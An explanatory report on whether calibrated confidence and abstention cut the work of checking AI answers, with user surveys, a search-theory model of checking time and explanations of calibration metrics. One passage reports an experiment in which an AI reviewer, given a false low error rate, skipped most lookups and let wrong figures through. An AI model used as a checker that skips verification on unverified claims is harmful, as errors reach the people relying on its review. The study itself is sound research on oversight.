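# Whether abstention and calibrated confidence reduce the work of checking AI assistants

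## What it costs to check an AI answer

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude make mistakes, and a wrong answer usually reads as fluently as a correct one. People who depend on an answer therefore have reason to check it, which takes time. Researchers and developers have proposed two remedies. The assistant can tell the user how sure it is, so that the user checks only the doubtful answers, or it can decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. Either remedy could reduce the work of checking, but it could also pass that work to someone else or lead people to skip checks they needed to make.

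For an experiment reported in *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) wrote a chatbot answer with deliberate errors about caring for a snake plant, a common houseplant. It says the plant needs water every day, direct sunlight and a temperature of 65 to 75°F (18 to 24°C). Only the temperature is right. The soil should dry out between waterings, and the plant belongs in indirect light or partial shade. A user cannot tell this from the wording, and must decide whether to look up all three instructions, some of them or none. Missing these errors could kill a houseplant, which is a small loss, but the researchers also wrote an answer with a far riskier error, giving the usual starting dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure, as 500 mg twice daily instead of 100 mg.

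### The work of checking

*Verification burden* is the work a user does to find out whether an answer is right. Researchers can measure it in minutes, items checked or mental workload, and these measures can disagree. Confirming ten dates involves more items than settling one disputed medical claim, but it may be quicker and less tiring. The user has to decide what to check, find evidence, judge it and correct any errors. Participants in the evaluation of *U-Lens* (2026), an interface for long AI answers, followed almost the same steps. They selected the content that seemed important to verify, chose an action for each item and recorded a judgment with any correction, with a limit of five "verification credits".

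In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) cite an estimate that 88% of utterances in information-seeking tasks contain claims worth checking. Nobody can realistically look up everything, so users have to decide what to check in nearly every answer.

Users mostly have to find the evidence for an AI answer themselves. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 368,644 real exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation. In 31.9% of them the assistant's answer invoked research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% of the answers contained a written web address. The 31.9% is probably too high, since a small audit suggested that about a third of the matches were false, and the 1.33% may be too low, since the released records may lack some links that users saw on screen. Even so, the gap is wide, and an answer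 that mentions an official report often gives the user no way to open it.

Opening a source does not establish whether an answer is correct either. Yazan and his co-authors tested participants on six factual questions for which online sources tend to conflict or mislead. Those who opened more ordinary web pages were no more accurate than those who opened fewer. After spending time opening pages, they still had to work out which one to believe.

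Repair includes asking the assistant again, which can use up the time the first answer saved. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (Viana, Erickson and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 36 graduate students at a US university about their use of AI. One doctoral student spent two hours rephrasing requests for help with a data task in the programming language R, without success, then learned the operation from documentation and videos in thirty minutes.

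*Managing Verification Debt* (2026) points out, in a discussion of AI in research, that reading the original sources or reproducing a result takes just as long when the output proves sound. A good answer saves the user only the work of making repairs. If nine answers in ten are right, a user who checks them all spends most of the time confirming things that needed no correction. A reliable signal of which answers are right might save that time.

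How much checking time can be saved depends on the person and the place. An expert may immediately spot an error that a novice needs an hour to find. Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025) surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria for *Alignment Debt*, and note that expensive mobile data, unreliable connections and a shortage of local reference sources make checking slower and harder.

### Why minutes alone mislead

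The quickest way to reduce verification burden is to stop checking, so any measure of time saved has to be reported with a count of escaped errors. An *escaped error* is a mistake by the assistant that is still in the work when the user has finished with it.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts who receive the same AI draft of a one-page brief. The brief contains figures from three companies' filings and would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One analyst checks the draft against the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six. On what Lijo calls the stopwatch view, the second analyst has saved more time. On his "ledger" view, the extra 28 minutes are not a true saving, because whoever finds the two wrong figures later will have to deal with them.

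The ledger view suits this question better because the person who saves the time is often not the person who suffers the error. It also fits the experience of the student who worked in R, who accepted AI-written code without noticing that it contained a function that simply generated the expected-looking output. The student eventually discovered the function after a graph stayed the same whatever data went into it.

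*Overreliance* means accepting a wrong answer, as this student did. *Underreliance* means rejecting a right answer, which usually wastes time because the user redoes sound work. A signal that makes people more suspicious of everything will reduce overreliance and increase underreliance, so a fall in escaped errors does not by itself show that the signal identifies mistakes well.

### Confidence, calibration and abstention

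*Stated confidence* is an assistant's indication of how likely its answer is to be right. It may be a number (85%), a label ("low confidence"), a phrase ("I'm not certain") or a mark on part of the text. Its usefulness depends on two properties that are easy to confuse.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and accuracy. If an assistant is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. *Discrimination* is how well an assistant's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whether or not the stated numbers match its accuracy.

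Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions, gets 80 right and attaches "80%" to every answer. Its calibration is perfect, but the user can't tell from the scores which 20 answers are wrong. Now suppose it attaches 99% to each right answer and 95% to each wrong one. Its discrimination is perfect, even though 95% is far too high for answers that are all wrong. A user who knows that the lower score marks the wrong answers can find all 20 errors by checking only those 20 answers, while a user who takes 95% at face value may check none of them. Discrimination helps users choose which answers to check, and calibration helps them judge whether an answer needs checking at all.

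The *review share* is the share of output a person must inspect to keep the remaining errors below a set limit. If the user in this example can tolerate no errors, the review share is 20% with the discriminating signal and 100% with the uniform one. Real signals fall between the two. The user could not learn from a single percentage under the snake plant answer, however good, that the temperature advice was right and the watering advice was wrong.

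*Abstention* means declining to give an answer, usually because the assistant is likely to be wrong or because the question has no answer. *Coverage* is the share of questions the assistant answers. If the same assistant declines 25 of the 100 questions, including 15 of the 20 it would have got wrong, coverage falls to 75% and the user faces five wrong answers instead of 20. But the user also has 25 questions with no answer, ten of which the assistant would have answered correctly. A user who still needs those answers has to research them instead of checking them.

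### How people check now

Whether abstention and calibrated confidence save time depends on how much people would check without them. In May 2025, Warren and her co-authors surveyed 1,000 US adults through the polling firm YouGov. All of them used an AI system at least once a month. Nearly all, 94.7%, said they verified answers some of the time but not always, while 14 people said they always did and 39 said they never did. The middle group is broad because the researchers asked about seven ways of checking, each on a scale from "never" to "always". It can include people who rarely glance at a source as well as people who check almost everything.

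The most common way to check an answer was to look things up online, followed by reviewing the sources the chatbot supplied and seeing what other people had written on the topic. Asking the chatbot for a confidence level and comparing several chatbots were among the least common. People may still use a confidence rating if it is displayed, because they don't have to take the extra step of asking for it. In the same survey, 79% rated it important to know when the AI was not confident about health or medical advice, compared with 59% for everyday information. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed separately said confidence could show "how much research I should put in myself".

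On average, respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that fact-checking takes too long (2.92 on a five-point scale) or that they check only when something seems obviously false (3.12). Their main motives for checking were accuracy for their own sake (58.5%) and accuracy before passing the information on (52.2%). High stakes prompted 38.9% to double-check. Respondents may have been neutral about the time partly because they check selectively.

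In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) asked similar questions of 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Among those who used AI assistants, 38% said they always verified the output, 51% said it depended on the situation and 11% said they never did. Those who checked selectively gave sensible reasons: the consequences of being wrong, their own knowledge of the subject and whether the answer seemed logical. Others relied on instinct, and one wrote, "If the answers seem strange to me, I follow my gut instinct." Instinct is a weak guide to plausible errors, which are the most likely to go unnoticed.

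The share of people who said they always verify, 38%, is far higher than 14 in 1,000. Differences in the questions and the samples probably explain much of the gap. Ryser and colleagues recruited through their university, LinkedIn and e-mail, and they showed participants an example of an AI error during the questionnaire. Some participants claimed to verify everything and then admitted relying on AI summaries uncritically. Ryser and colleagues also cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. Self-reports are much better evidence of how people think about checking than of how often they do it.

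Yazan and colleagues avoided the problem by recording behaviour. Their 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answer already on the screen, and for each participant about half of those answers were wrong. A browser extension logged the web pages they opened. Of the participants, 82 consulted a source other than an AI tool on all six questions, 63 did so on none, and only 54 did so on some. Their general trust in chatbots had a large effect on whether they looked elsewhere, but whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect. The design may exaggerate the split between people who always checked and people who never did, since six quiz questions with the same small reward gave them little reason to vary their habits. The results still suggest that, without help, users are not good at choosing which answers to check.

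In chat records from everyday use, Biswas and Lin found that users visibly questioned or disputed the answer in 28.7% of qualifying exchanges, although the records don't include checks made outside the chat. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), based on 9,830 conversations with the company's assistant Claude, found that users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question the reasoning when the output was a finished product such as code or a document. Anthropic acknowledges that these users may have run the code or tested the document elsewhere.

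Some people stop using the assistant for tasks where checking takes too much work. Of the 36 students whom Viana and colleagues interviewed, 31 verified output outside the AI tool, and 22 had given up on it for certain tasks. One had stopped asking for research papers because the tool kept inventing them, and sorting through the results took "as much time or more" than finding real ones. The researchers conclude that the tool saves time only if prompting, verifying and repairing together take less time than the old way of working. A small interview study cannot show how common this is, but records of AI use leave out some of the tasks that take the most work to check, because people have stopped bringing them to the assistant.

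A confidence signal would therefore affect users differently depending on how much they already check. Someone who checks every answer could save a good deal of time if most answers were marked high-confidence and those answers were reliably correct. For users who check nothing, the best result would be that a warning prompts them to look something up, which would take more time but catch errors.

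A fair test has to capture both. It would give people the same kinds of task with and without the signal and time them until the work is ready to use, including time spent on repairs, on questions the assistant declined and on checking passed to a colleague. Lijo proposes measuring time saved together with the change in escaped errors, which an independent auditor counts without knowing who had the AI's help. The same two measures can test either a confidence signal or abstention, by showing whether total minutes fall without a rise in escaped errors.

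## How much checking an answer deserves

Checking has diminishing returns. The first few minutes may turn up an error that would have wasted hours, but by the thirtieth minute the user is usually confirming what they already believe. Lijo uses a model from search theory to work out when to stop checking. B. O. Koopman set out the theory for the US Navy in 1946.

### The search model

The model uses four quantities:

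- q is the chance that an answer contains an error that matters.
- κ (kappa) is the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there.
- R is the number of minutes it takes to repair an error once the user has found it.
- c is the number of minutes an escaped error costs later, whoever has to deal with it.

If the answer contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − exp(−V/κ). This formula applies when the checker searches steadily with no idea where the error is, so each further minute has the same chance of revealing an error not yet found. With κ = 5, the checker finds 63% of errors in five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen.

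In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes (R), and an error that escapes checking wastes 600 minutes (c). Suppose an answer has a 10% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, checking initially finds the error at a rate of 1/κ, or 0.2 per minute. Finding it replaces a 600-minute loss with a 10-minute repair, which saves 590 minutes (c − R). The first minute of checking therefore saves about 0.1 × 0.2 × 590, or 11.8 minutes, on average.

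Checking pays only if that first minute is worth more than the minute it takes. The break-even error rate, which Lijo writes q†, is

q† = κ/(c − R)

In the example it is 5/590, or about 0.85%. If an answer is less likely than that to be wrong, the user should not check it at all. Above that rate, each further minute is worth less than the one before, and its value falls to exactly one minute after

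V* = κ ln(q/q†)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For the answer with a 10% chance of error, V* is 12.3 minutes. The table applies the formula to other error rates at the same costs.

| Chance that an answer is wrong | Best checking time per answer | Errors left per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20.4 minutes | 8.5 |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 8.5 |
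| 0.5% | none | 5 |
| 0.1% | none | 1 |

### Why a better assistant may not leave fewer errors

The last column stays at 8.5 until the assistant is good enough to use unchecked. A sensible user stops checking once the chance that an undetected error remains has fallen to q†, because after that another minute of checking saves less than a minute. This stopping point is the same for every assistant whose error rate q is above q†, so a better one shortens the checking without making the final work more accurate. Substituting the formula for V* into the escaped-error rate, q × exp(−V*/κ), gives q†.

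The time saved depends on the logarithm of the error rate, so cutting errors tenfold removes about 2.3κ minutes of checking, or 11.5 minutes in the example, provided the lower rate is still above q†. If the stakes put q† below 0.1%, going from 90% to 99% accuracy saves as much checking time as going from 99% to 99.9%.

The threshold depends heavily on the stakes. If an escaped error wastes one hour instead of ten, q† rises to 10%, and an answer with a 10% chance of error no longer needs checking. Advice about a houseplant therefore deserves less checking than a dose of labetalol, even if the assistant is equally reliable about both.

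Before users stop checking, they also need to know that the error rate is below q†, and finding that out takes work. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.85%, someone has to audit 352 answers and find no errors. The rule of thumb is 3/q† error-free answers on the same kind of task. The same arithmetic would apply to answers marked "high confidence". At these stakes, someone would have to check about 350 of them before users could safely stop checking the rest.

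### The price of trusting too much

So far the user has known the true error rate. Now suppose the user thinks errors are m times rarer than they are. If both the believed and the true rate are above q†, the user checks for κ ln m fewer minutes and lets through m times as many errors. Counting the later damage, the mistake costs

κ(m − 1 − ln m)

minutes per answer. With κ = 5 and m = 10, the user finishes each answer about 12 minutes sooner and loses 33.5 minutes overall. Someone timing the work would see only the 12 minutes gained.

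Overestimating the error rate leads to a smaller loss than underestimating it. Under the same assumptions, a user who thinks errors are ten times more common than they are loses about 7 minutes per answer, all of it on unnecessary checking. Underestimating leads to a larger loss because missed errors increase in proportion to m, while checking time changes only with the logarithm of m. If the user believes the error rate is below q† when it is actually above, they stop checking altogether. The loss is then smaller than the formula gives for m, because checking time cannot fall below zero.

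### What a confidence signal adds

Lijo's model assumes the same error rate for every answer. If a calibrated signal provides a separate error rate for each answer, the same formula can set a checking time for each one. The calculations below extend the model in this way, using Lijo's example costs. This extension is not in his paper.

Suppose a user has 100 answers and, as far as the user can tell, each has a 10% chance of being wrong. The best policy is to check each for 12.3 minutes, about 1,234 minutes in all. If a signal separates them into 80 answers with a 2% chance of error and 20 with a 42% chance, the average is still 10%, but the best policy is now to spend 4.3 minutes on each of the 80 and 19.5 minutes on each of the 20, about 734 minutes in all. The expected number of errors the user misses is about 0.85 either way, so the signal saves 500 minutes with no loss of quality.

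All of the saving comes from the answers the assistant is surer of, since the doubtful ones get more time than before. But the surer answers still need some checking. Skipping all 80 of them would save another 343 minutes, but 1.6 errors would escape from that group instead of 0.7. At ten hours per error, the additional errors would take up about 200 minutes more than the user saved by skipping the checks. The same loss would follow if the signal gave those answers a 0.2% chance of being wrong instead of 2%. It would still separate the two groups just as well, but a user who relied on its numbers would check none of the 80.

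A signal that better separates right answers from wrong ones can reduce both checking time and the number of errors that escape. If it separated the answers into 90 with a 0.5% chance of error and ten with a 95.5% chance, the user could leave the 90 unchecked and spend 236 minutes on the other ten. About 0.5 errors would escape instead of 0.85, because most answers would now have a lower chance of error than the threshold allows.

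Making answers easier to check may do as much good as a signal. Suppose the assistant gives no signal but links each claim to the right passage in a source, so that finding an error takes 2.5 minutes on average instead of five. Checking the 100 answers then takes about 790 minutes, slightly more than with the first signal, but the number of escaped errors halves to 0.42. Lijo notes more generally that making checking easier lowers q† itself, whereas making the assistant more accurate does not.

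When an assistant is already accurate enough to use unchecked, a signal adds checking work instead of reducing it. Suppose 1,000 answers contain five errors. Without a signal, the user should check nothing and accept the errors. Now suppose a signal identifies 40 answers that each have a 5% chance of being wrong. Each is worth 8.9 minutes of checking, so the user spends about 355 minutes checking, plus the time for a few repairs. This catches 1.7 errors on average and saves about 625 minutes once the later damage is counted. The signal is worthwhile, but it would look like a failure in a study that measured only the user's time.

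Most people do not start from the best checking policy, so the same signal can lead some to check more and others to check less. In the example of 100 answers with ten expected errors, someone who had been checking nothing would now spend 734 minutes checking and about 90 on repairs, and would let through fewer than one error instead of ten. Someone who had been spending 20 minutes on every answer would save 1,266 minutes, although escaped errors would rise from about 0.2 to 0.85. Under the assumptions used here, that trade is worthwhile. But a simple before-and-after comparison would credit the signal with all 1,266 minutes, when the user could have saved 766 of them without it by giving up excessive checking.

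If the assistant declined the 20 doubtful questions instead of marking them, research would replace the checking and might take longer.

### A test with an AI reviewer

Lijo tested part of the model on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, in 540 separate sessions. Another Claude model drafted short briefs, each giving the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies, nine figures in all. Lijo planted a wrong figure in some of the drafts, such as a figure from an earlier period or one with two digits swapped. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and a missed error as ten hours, so checking all nine lines was worthwhile if the chance of an error in the brief was above 4.5%.

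The reviewer checked more as the error rate rose when Lijo told it the true rate. The formula recommends adjusting effort gradually, but in 96% of 120 reviews the reviewer looked up either none or all of the nine lines. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three reviews out of four. At 5% it checked every line in just over half of the reviews, and at 10% and above it always checked every line. A single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors, so partial checks would have been useful, but at these costs the reviewer lost little by skipping them.

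Lijo then told the reviewer that 3% of a set of 40 drafts contained a wrong figure, when the true rate was 30%. The reviewer made no lookups in 29 of the 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the final brief in 22.5% of cases. No wrong figures reached the brief when the reviewer knew the true rate. The false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but caused 135 minutes of later damage. Whenever the reviewer looked up a line that exposed the error, it corrected the figure, so the harm came entirely from making fewer lookups.

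Warning the reviewer helped little. In another 40 reviews, Lijo also told the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of them, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified but checked nothing. Wrong figures still reached 17.5% of the briefs.

The experiment provides no direct evidence about people. It tested one AI model whose instructions stated the costs, and a reviewer like that is supposed to follow its instructions. It also did not test the constant escape rate, because nine lookups were enough to find every error. It is relevant, however, to systems in which one AI checks another's work, where a wrong confidence figure could stop the checking completely.

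### When someone else pays for the error

Lijo assumes that the user counts the full loss from a missed error, even if someone else will bear it. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, a worker decides whether to hand a task to an AI and how hard to check the result. The worker weighs personal rewards and losses, while the employer has more to lose from a mistake. A common choice for the chance of catching an error has the same form as Lijo's, 1 − exp(−αs), where s is the effort spent checking and α is the worker's skill at it.

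The gap between the worker's interests and the employer's can let many more errors escape. In Lijo's example, suppose the worker feels only a tenth of the damage, 60 minutes instead of 600. The worker then checks only answers with more than a 10% chance of error, and errors escape at nearly twelve times the rate that would suit the employer. A perfectly calibrated signal would not close the gap, because the worker has not misjudged the assistant.

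Huang and colleagues find that workers fall into three groups: those who do the task themselves, those who delegate and check, and those who delegate without checking. A small change in a worker's skill or the AI's quality can abruptly move the worker between groups. These jumps come partly from the assumption that the value of delegation is proportional to the share of work delegated. Adding a penalty that rises faster than that share leads to some partial delegation and makes the shifts more gradual, though poor checkers can still delegate too much.

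A better AI can make the final work worse. In the researchers' numerical example, workers succeed 75% of the time on their own and the AI succeeds 65% of the time. When the AI's rate rises to 70%, some workers who are quick at the task but bad at spotting errors stop doing it themselves and hand it over unchecked, so the success rate on their tasks falls from 75% to 70%. This happens more often when workers overestimate the AI. A tight time limit can also make it more common, because workers may not have time to do the task by hand. Paying workers for checking that the employer can observe makes it less common.

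Huang and colleagues used records of one clinician reading 38 chest X-rays to show how the model could use real data. The clinician got every finding right on 44.7% of cases when working alone and 39.5% with the AI's help, when the work took about a third less time. That resembles the over-trust Lijo describes, but the drop amounts to two X-rays, and the researchers present the exercise as an illustration, not a test of their theory.

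### Whether people weigh the costs

Both models assume that people compare the effort of checking with what is at stake. The best experimental support comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), which reports five studies with 731 participants. People picked the true exit of a maze from four options, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. They could accept a suggestion or trace the route themselves.

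When the mazes were larger, and so harder to check, people accepted more of the wrong suggestions. Highlighting the AI's route on the hardest mazes reduced overreliance, since a wrong route visibly ran through a wall. Listing the same route in words ("left, up, right") was no better than giving no explanation. In an exploratory group of 15 people, overreliance fell to zero when the highlight turned blue after crossing a wall. In the fourth study, 114 people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent.

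These results fit the search model, in which the share of an assistant's errors that a user accepts, q†/q, rises when checking is slower and falls when errors do more harm. But the experiments test only the direction of those effects, and in a setting far from ordinary AI use. The stakes were small, the explanations always showed exactly where the AI had gone wrong, and a maze has one right answer that anyone can confirm with enough patience.

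Rewards may do less to improve fact-checking. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked online workers to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. A bonus for accuracy did not significantly improve their judgments or reduce overreliance, and accuracy with and without the bonus differed by less than two percentage points. This may be because a motivated person can always trace a maze to the end but may not know how to settle a factual question, so spending more time on it would find few additional errors.

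People's descriptions of their own checking roughly match the models' assumptions. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users, who said they checked less when the stakes were low, when they were short of time or when the assistant had done well before. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Some had chosen to check less, while others noticed they were doing so only after something had gone wrong.

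### Where the assumptions fail

The most doubtful assumption in the search model is that a person with enough time will find any error. Dissanayake and colleagues also gave 36 people programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily noticed the fault when the code visibly failed its tests, but often missed it and felt confident when the code passed. Some ran general checks that could not have exposed the fault, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

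The conclusion that better assistants do not improve quality no longer holds if users cannot recognise some errors. Suppose a user can never recognise one error in five, however long they check. With Lijo's costs and an error rate of 10%, the best policy then leaves errors in 2.85% of answers instead of 0.85%. Halving the assistant's error rate lowers that to 1.85%. The only protection against these errors is an assistant that makes fewer of them or a signal that sends the answer to somebody better able to judge it.

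The formulas also depend on how the chance of finding an error changes over time. Lijo tried versions in which a hidden error becomes easier or harder to find as the search goes on. In these versions, checking time no longer followed the logarithm of the error rate, and the number of escaped errors was no longer constant. Over-trust still made the work no slower and no more accurate in all 12 comparisons. That result holds however the chance of detection rises with time, so it is safer to rely on than any specific estimate of checking time.

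Lijo also assumes that the user sets a checking time in advance and keeps to it. If the user instead stops on finding an error, the escape rate is 0.84% when 2% of answers are wrong and 0.60% when 30% are. Slightly more errors then escape when the assistant is better, because fewer checks end early. Lijo further assumes that an answer has at most one error that matters and that repairs always work. The snake plant advice had two errors in three instructions, so someone who stopped after correcting the watering would still have put the plant in direct sun.

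A user's belief about the error rate is also likely to change. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) proposes that people average what they are told about an assistant with what they see of it. Suppose a user hears that an assistant is right 90% of the time and gives that statement the weight of 20 observed answers. After 20 correct answers in a row, the user will believe the assistant is right 95% of the time. An assistant that is right 90% of the time will produce such a run about one time in eight. The user would then expect half as many errors as the assistant makes and, using Lijo's figures, lose about 1.5 minutes per answer by checking too little.

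Trattner also points to a benefit of checking that measuring time alone would miss. People who work out whether the evidence supports a claim get practice, and may do it better months later without the assistant. His theory predicts that people learn less from an assistant they believe is always right, even if it explains every answer correctly, because they check less. He has so far explored this only in simulations. If he is right, a good signal that saves users time also takes away some of their practice, and they may later be slower to find errors in the answers that still need checking.

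## How confidence is produced and measured

The search model requires a probability of error for each answer, which an AI assistant does not automatically provide. Developers can estimate it from the probabilities the assistant assigns to its own words, from its stated confidence, from agreement among repeated answers, or with a separate estimator trained on graded answers. These four estimates often disagree, as do the usual measures of their quality.

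### Where a confidence score comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every candidate for the next token a probability. If the answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, the probability of that letter can serve as a confidence score without extra computation. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don’t Know*, found that this works fairly well and works better in more capable models. The method stops working when the model answers in its own words, because many sentences can express the same fact and a correct one may have a low probability only because the model could have phrased it differently. Adjusting for the length of the answer did not solve the problem.

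When a model writes out its reasoning, the reasoning has usually settled the answer before the model states it, so the answer's tokens have probabilities close to 100% even when the reasoning was wrong. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested token probabilities as a measure of confidence on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several passages. The probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones better than any other method in the comparison, but overstated the model's accuracy by about 36 percentage points.

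The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is. This takes one response and, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *ConfidenceBench*, works with commercial models, whose token probabilities are often unavailable. But the numbers tend to bunch near the top of the scale, and they change with the wording of the request. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models for a confidence from 0 to 100 on 15,000 answers, and 87% of the replies were 90 or higher. They also offered the models one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and nothing for passing. Under this scoring, passing is the better choice only if the chance of being right is below two thirds. Yet the models passed on 27% of the questions for which they had given a confidence of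 at least 90. Their scores on the 0–100 scale also had almost no correlation (0.13) with their choices from five labels running from "certain" to "no idea". Larger models do better, but any model's stated percentage depends partly on how it was requested.

Developers can also ask a model the same question many times and count how often the most common answer comes up. If the model answers in sentences, a program first groups those that mean the same thing. This method helps detect errors that vary between responses, but not mistakes the model makes every time. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 responses that 53 participants in a graduate computing course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 responses to each question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the full GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time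 in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

GPT-4.1 mini was about as accurate as the larger GPT-4.1, but its repeated answers agreed less often, which made their agreement a better guide to whether they were correct. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, but in a smaller check on three Claude models, including Opus 4.7, Ding found the same overconfidence in the strongest of them. The smaller GPT and Claude models also chose the same wrong options more often than chance would explain, so agreement between two companies' models is weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seems. Producing ten answers also costs about ten times as much as producing one, and sorting them by meaning can take up to 45 comparisons.

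A trained estimator learns from answers already marked right or wrong. It may be a second language model or a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the first model's internal activity. Kapoor and colleagues found that 1,000 graded answers were enough to train an estimator that beat both asking the model for its confidence and sampling several answers from it. They also found that an estimator could learn to judge other models' answers. However, an estimator may not work on unfamiliar material. Damani and colleagues trained one on HotpotQA. Its scores were off by an average of 7 percentage points on HotpotQA and 24 points on six other sets of questions.

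Probes may also pick up something much simpler than the model's knowledge, such as which kinds of question tend to produce inconsistent answers. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict, before the model had written anything, whether its answers to a repeated question would disagree. Probes on the model's early layers seemed to do this well for factual questions. But in nine of eleven tests, a program that used only the words of the question did as well or better.

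### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions and get 900 right. Model A gives every answer a confidence of 90%. Model B gives 800 answers a confidence of 80%, and 99% of those are right. It gives the other 200 a confidence of 60%, and 54% of those are right. The user wants no more than 1% of the final work to be wrong. For simplicity, assume that a review catches every error in the answers it covers.

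| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Expected calibration error (0 is best) | 0 | 0.164 |
| Brier score (0 is best) | 0.090 | 0.087 |
| AUROC (1 is best) | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| Share of output to review | 90% | 20% |

With Model A, the user has no reason to review one answer before another, so finding 90 of the 100 errors means reviewing 900 answers. With Model B, the user reviews the 200 answers marked 60% and corrects 92 errors. Eight errors remain among the other 800 answers, so 0.8% of the final answers are wrong. Only some of the standard measures reflect this difference in work.

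*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the most common measure of calibration. Researchers sort answers into groups by stated confidence, often ten groups of equal width, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each:

ECE = Σ [n(b)/N] × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

N is the number of answers, n(b) is the number in group b, acc(b) is the share of those answers that are correct, and conf(b) is their average stated confidence. Model A has one group, and its accuracy equals its average confidence, so its ECE is 0. Model B's ECE is 0.8 × |0.99 − 0.80| + 0.2 × |0.54 − 0.60| = 0.164, so its stated confidence is off by 16.4 percentage points on average.

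A low ECE means that, averaged over many answers, the model's confidence roughly matches how often it is right. The scores may still not help a user choose what to check, and Model A's don't. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) points out that ECE also depends on the number of groups, and that a model that is nearly always right can score well by being highly confident about everything. Developers can also lower the ECE of an overconfident model by reducing all its scores together, which *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) describes in some existing methods. This brings average confidence closer to accuracy but doesn't help the user tell which answers are wrong.

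*AUROC*, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures discrimination. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random. AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher confidence, counting a tie as half:

AUROC = P(right answer has higher confidence) + ½ × P(tie)

Model A scores 0.5, which is no better than chance, because every pair is a tie. Model B gives its higher confidence to 88% of the right answers and its lower confidence to 92% of the wrong ones, so the right answer has more confidence than the wrong one in 0.88 × 0.92, or 81%, of pairs. Another 18% are ties, which count as half, so the score is 0.90.

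If a model has a high AUROC, a user who checks its least confident answers first will find errors faster than by checking at random, even if the confidence scores are inaccurate. AUROC does not measure how much the user has to check, because it averages over every possible cut-off. Suppose Model C gives low confidence to 80 answers, all wrong, and high confidence to the other 920, of which 20 are wrong. Its accuracy is 90% and its AUROC is 0.90, the same as Model B's. But to get errors down to 1%, the user would have to review the 80 low-confidence answers and half of the rest, which is 54% of the output. If the user could tolerate 2% errors, Model C would be the better choice, because reviewing 8% of its output would be enough, compared with about 17% for Model B.

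The *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, combines calibration and discrimination in one number. It is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the result:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (s − y)²

where s is the stated confidence in an answer, and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer stated at 99% adds 0.98 to the sum, while one stated at 60% adds only 0.36. The score splits into three parts:

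Brier = calibration error − resolution + base uncertainty

- Calibration error is Σ [n(b)/N] × (conf(b) − acc(b))², which is like ECE but with squared gaps.
- Resolution is Σ [n(b)/N] × (acc(b) − a)², where a is the overall accuracy. It is high when some groups of answers are much more accurate than others.
- Base uncertainty is a(1 − a), which depends only on how often the model is right.

The split is exact if all the answers in a group have the same stated confidence. Base uncertainty is 0.09 for both models. Model A has no calibration error and no resolution, so its Brier score is 0.09. Model B has a calibration error of 0.0296 and a resolution of 0.0324, so its score is 0.0872. The scores are almost equal because Model B's calibration error cancels nearly all the benefit of sorting its answers well. Changing its confidence labels to 99% and 54% would lower its score to 0.058 without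 changing which answers the user should review. A Brier score alone is therefore hard to act on, and resolution matters most for deciding what to check.

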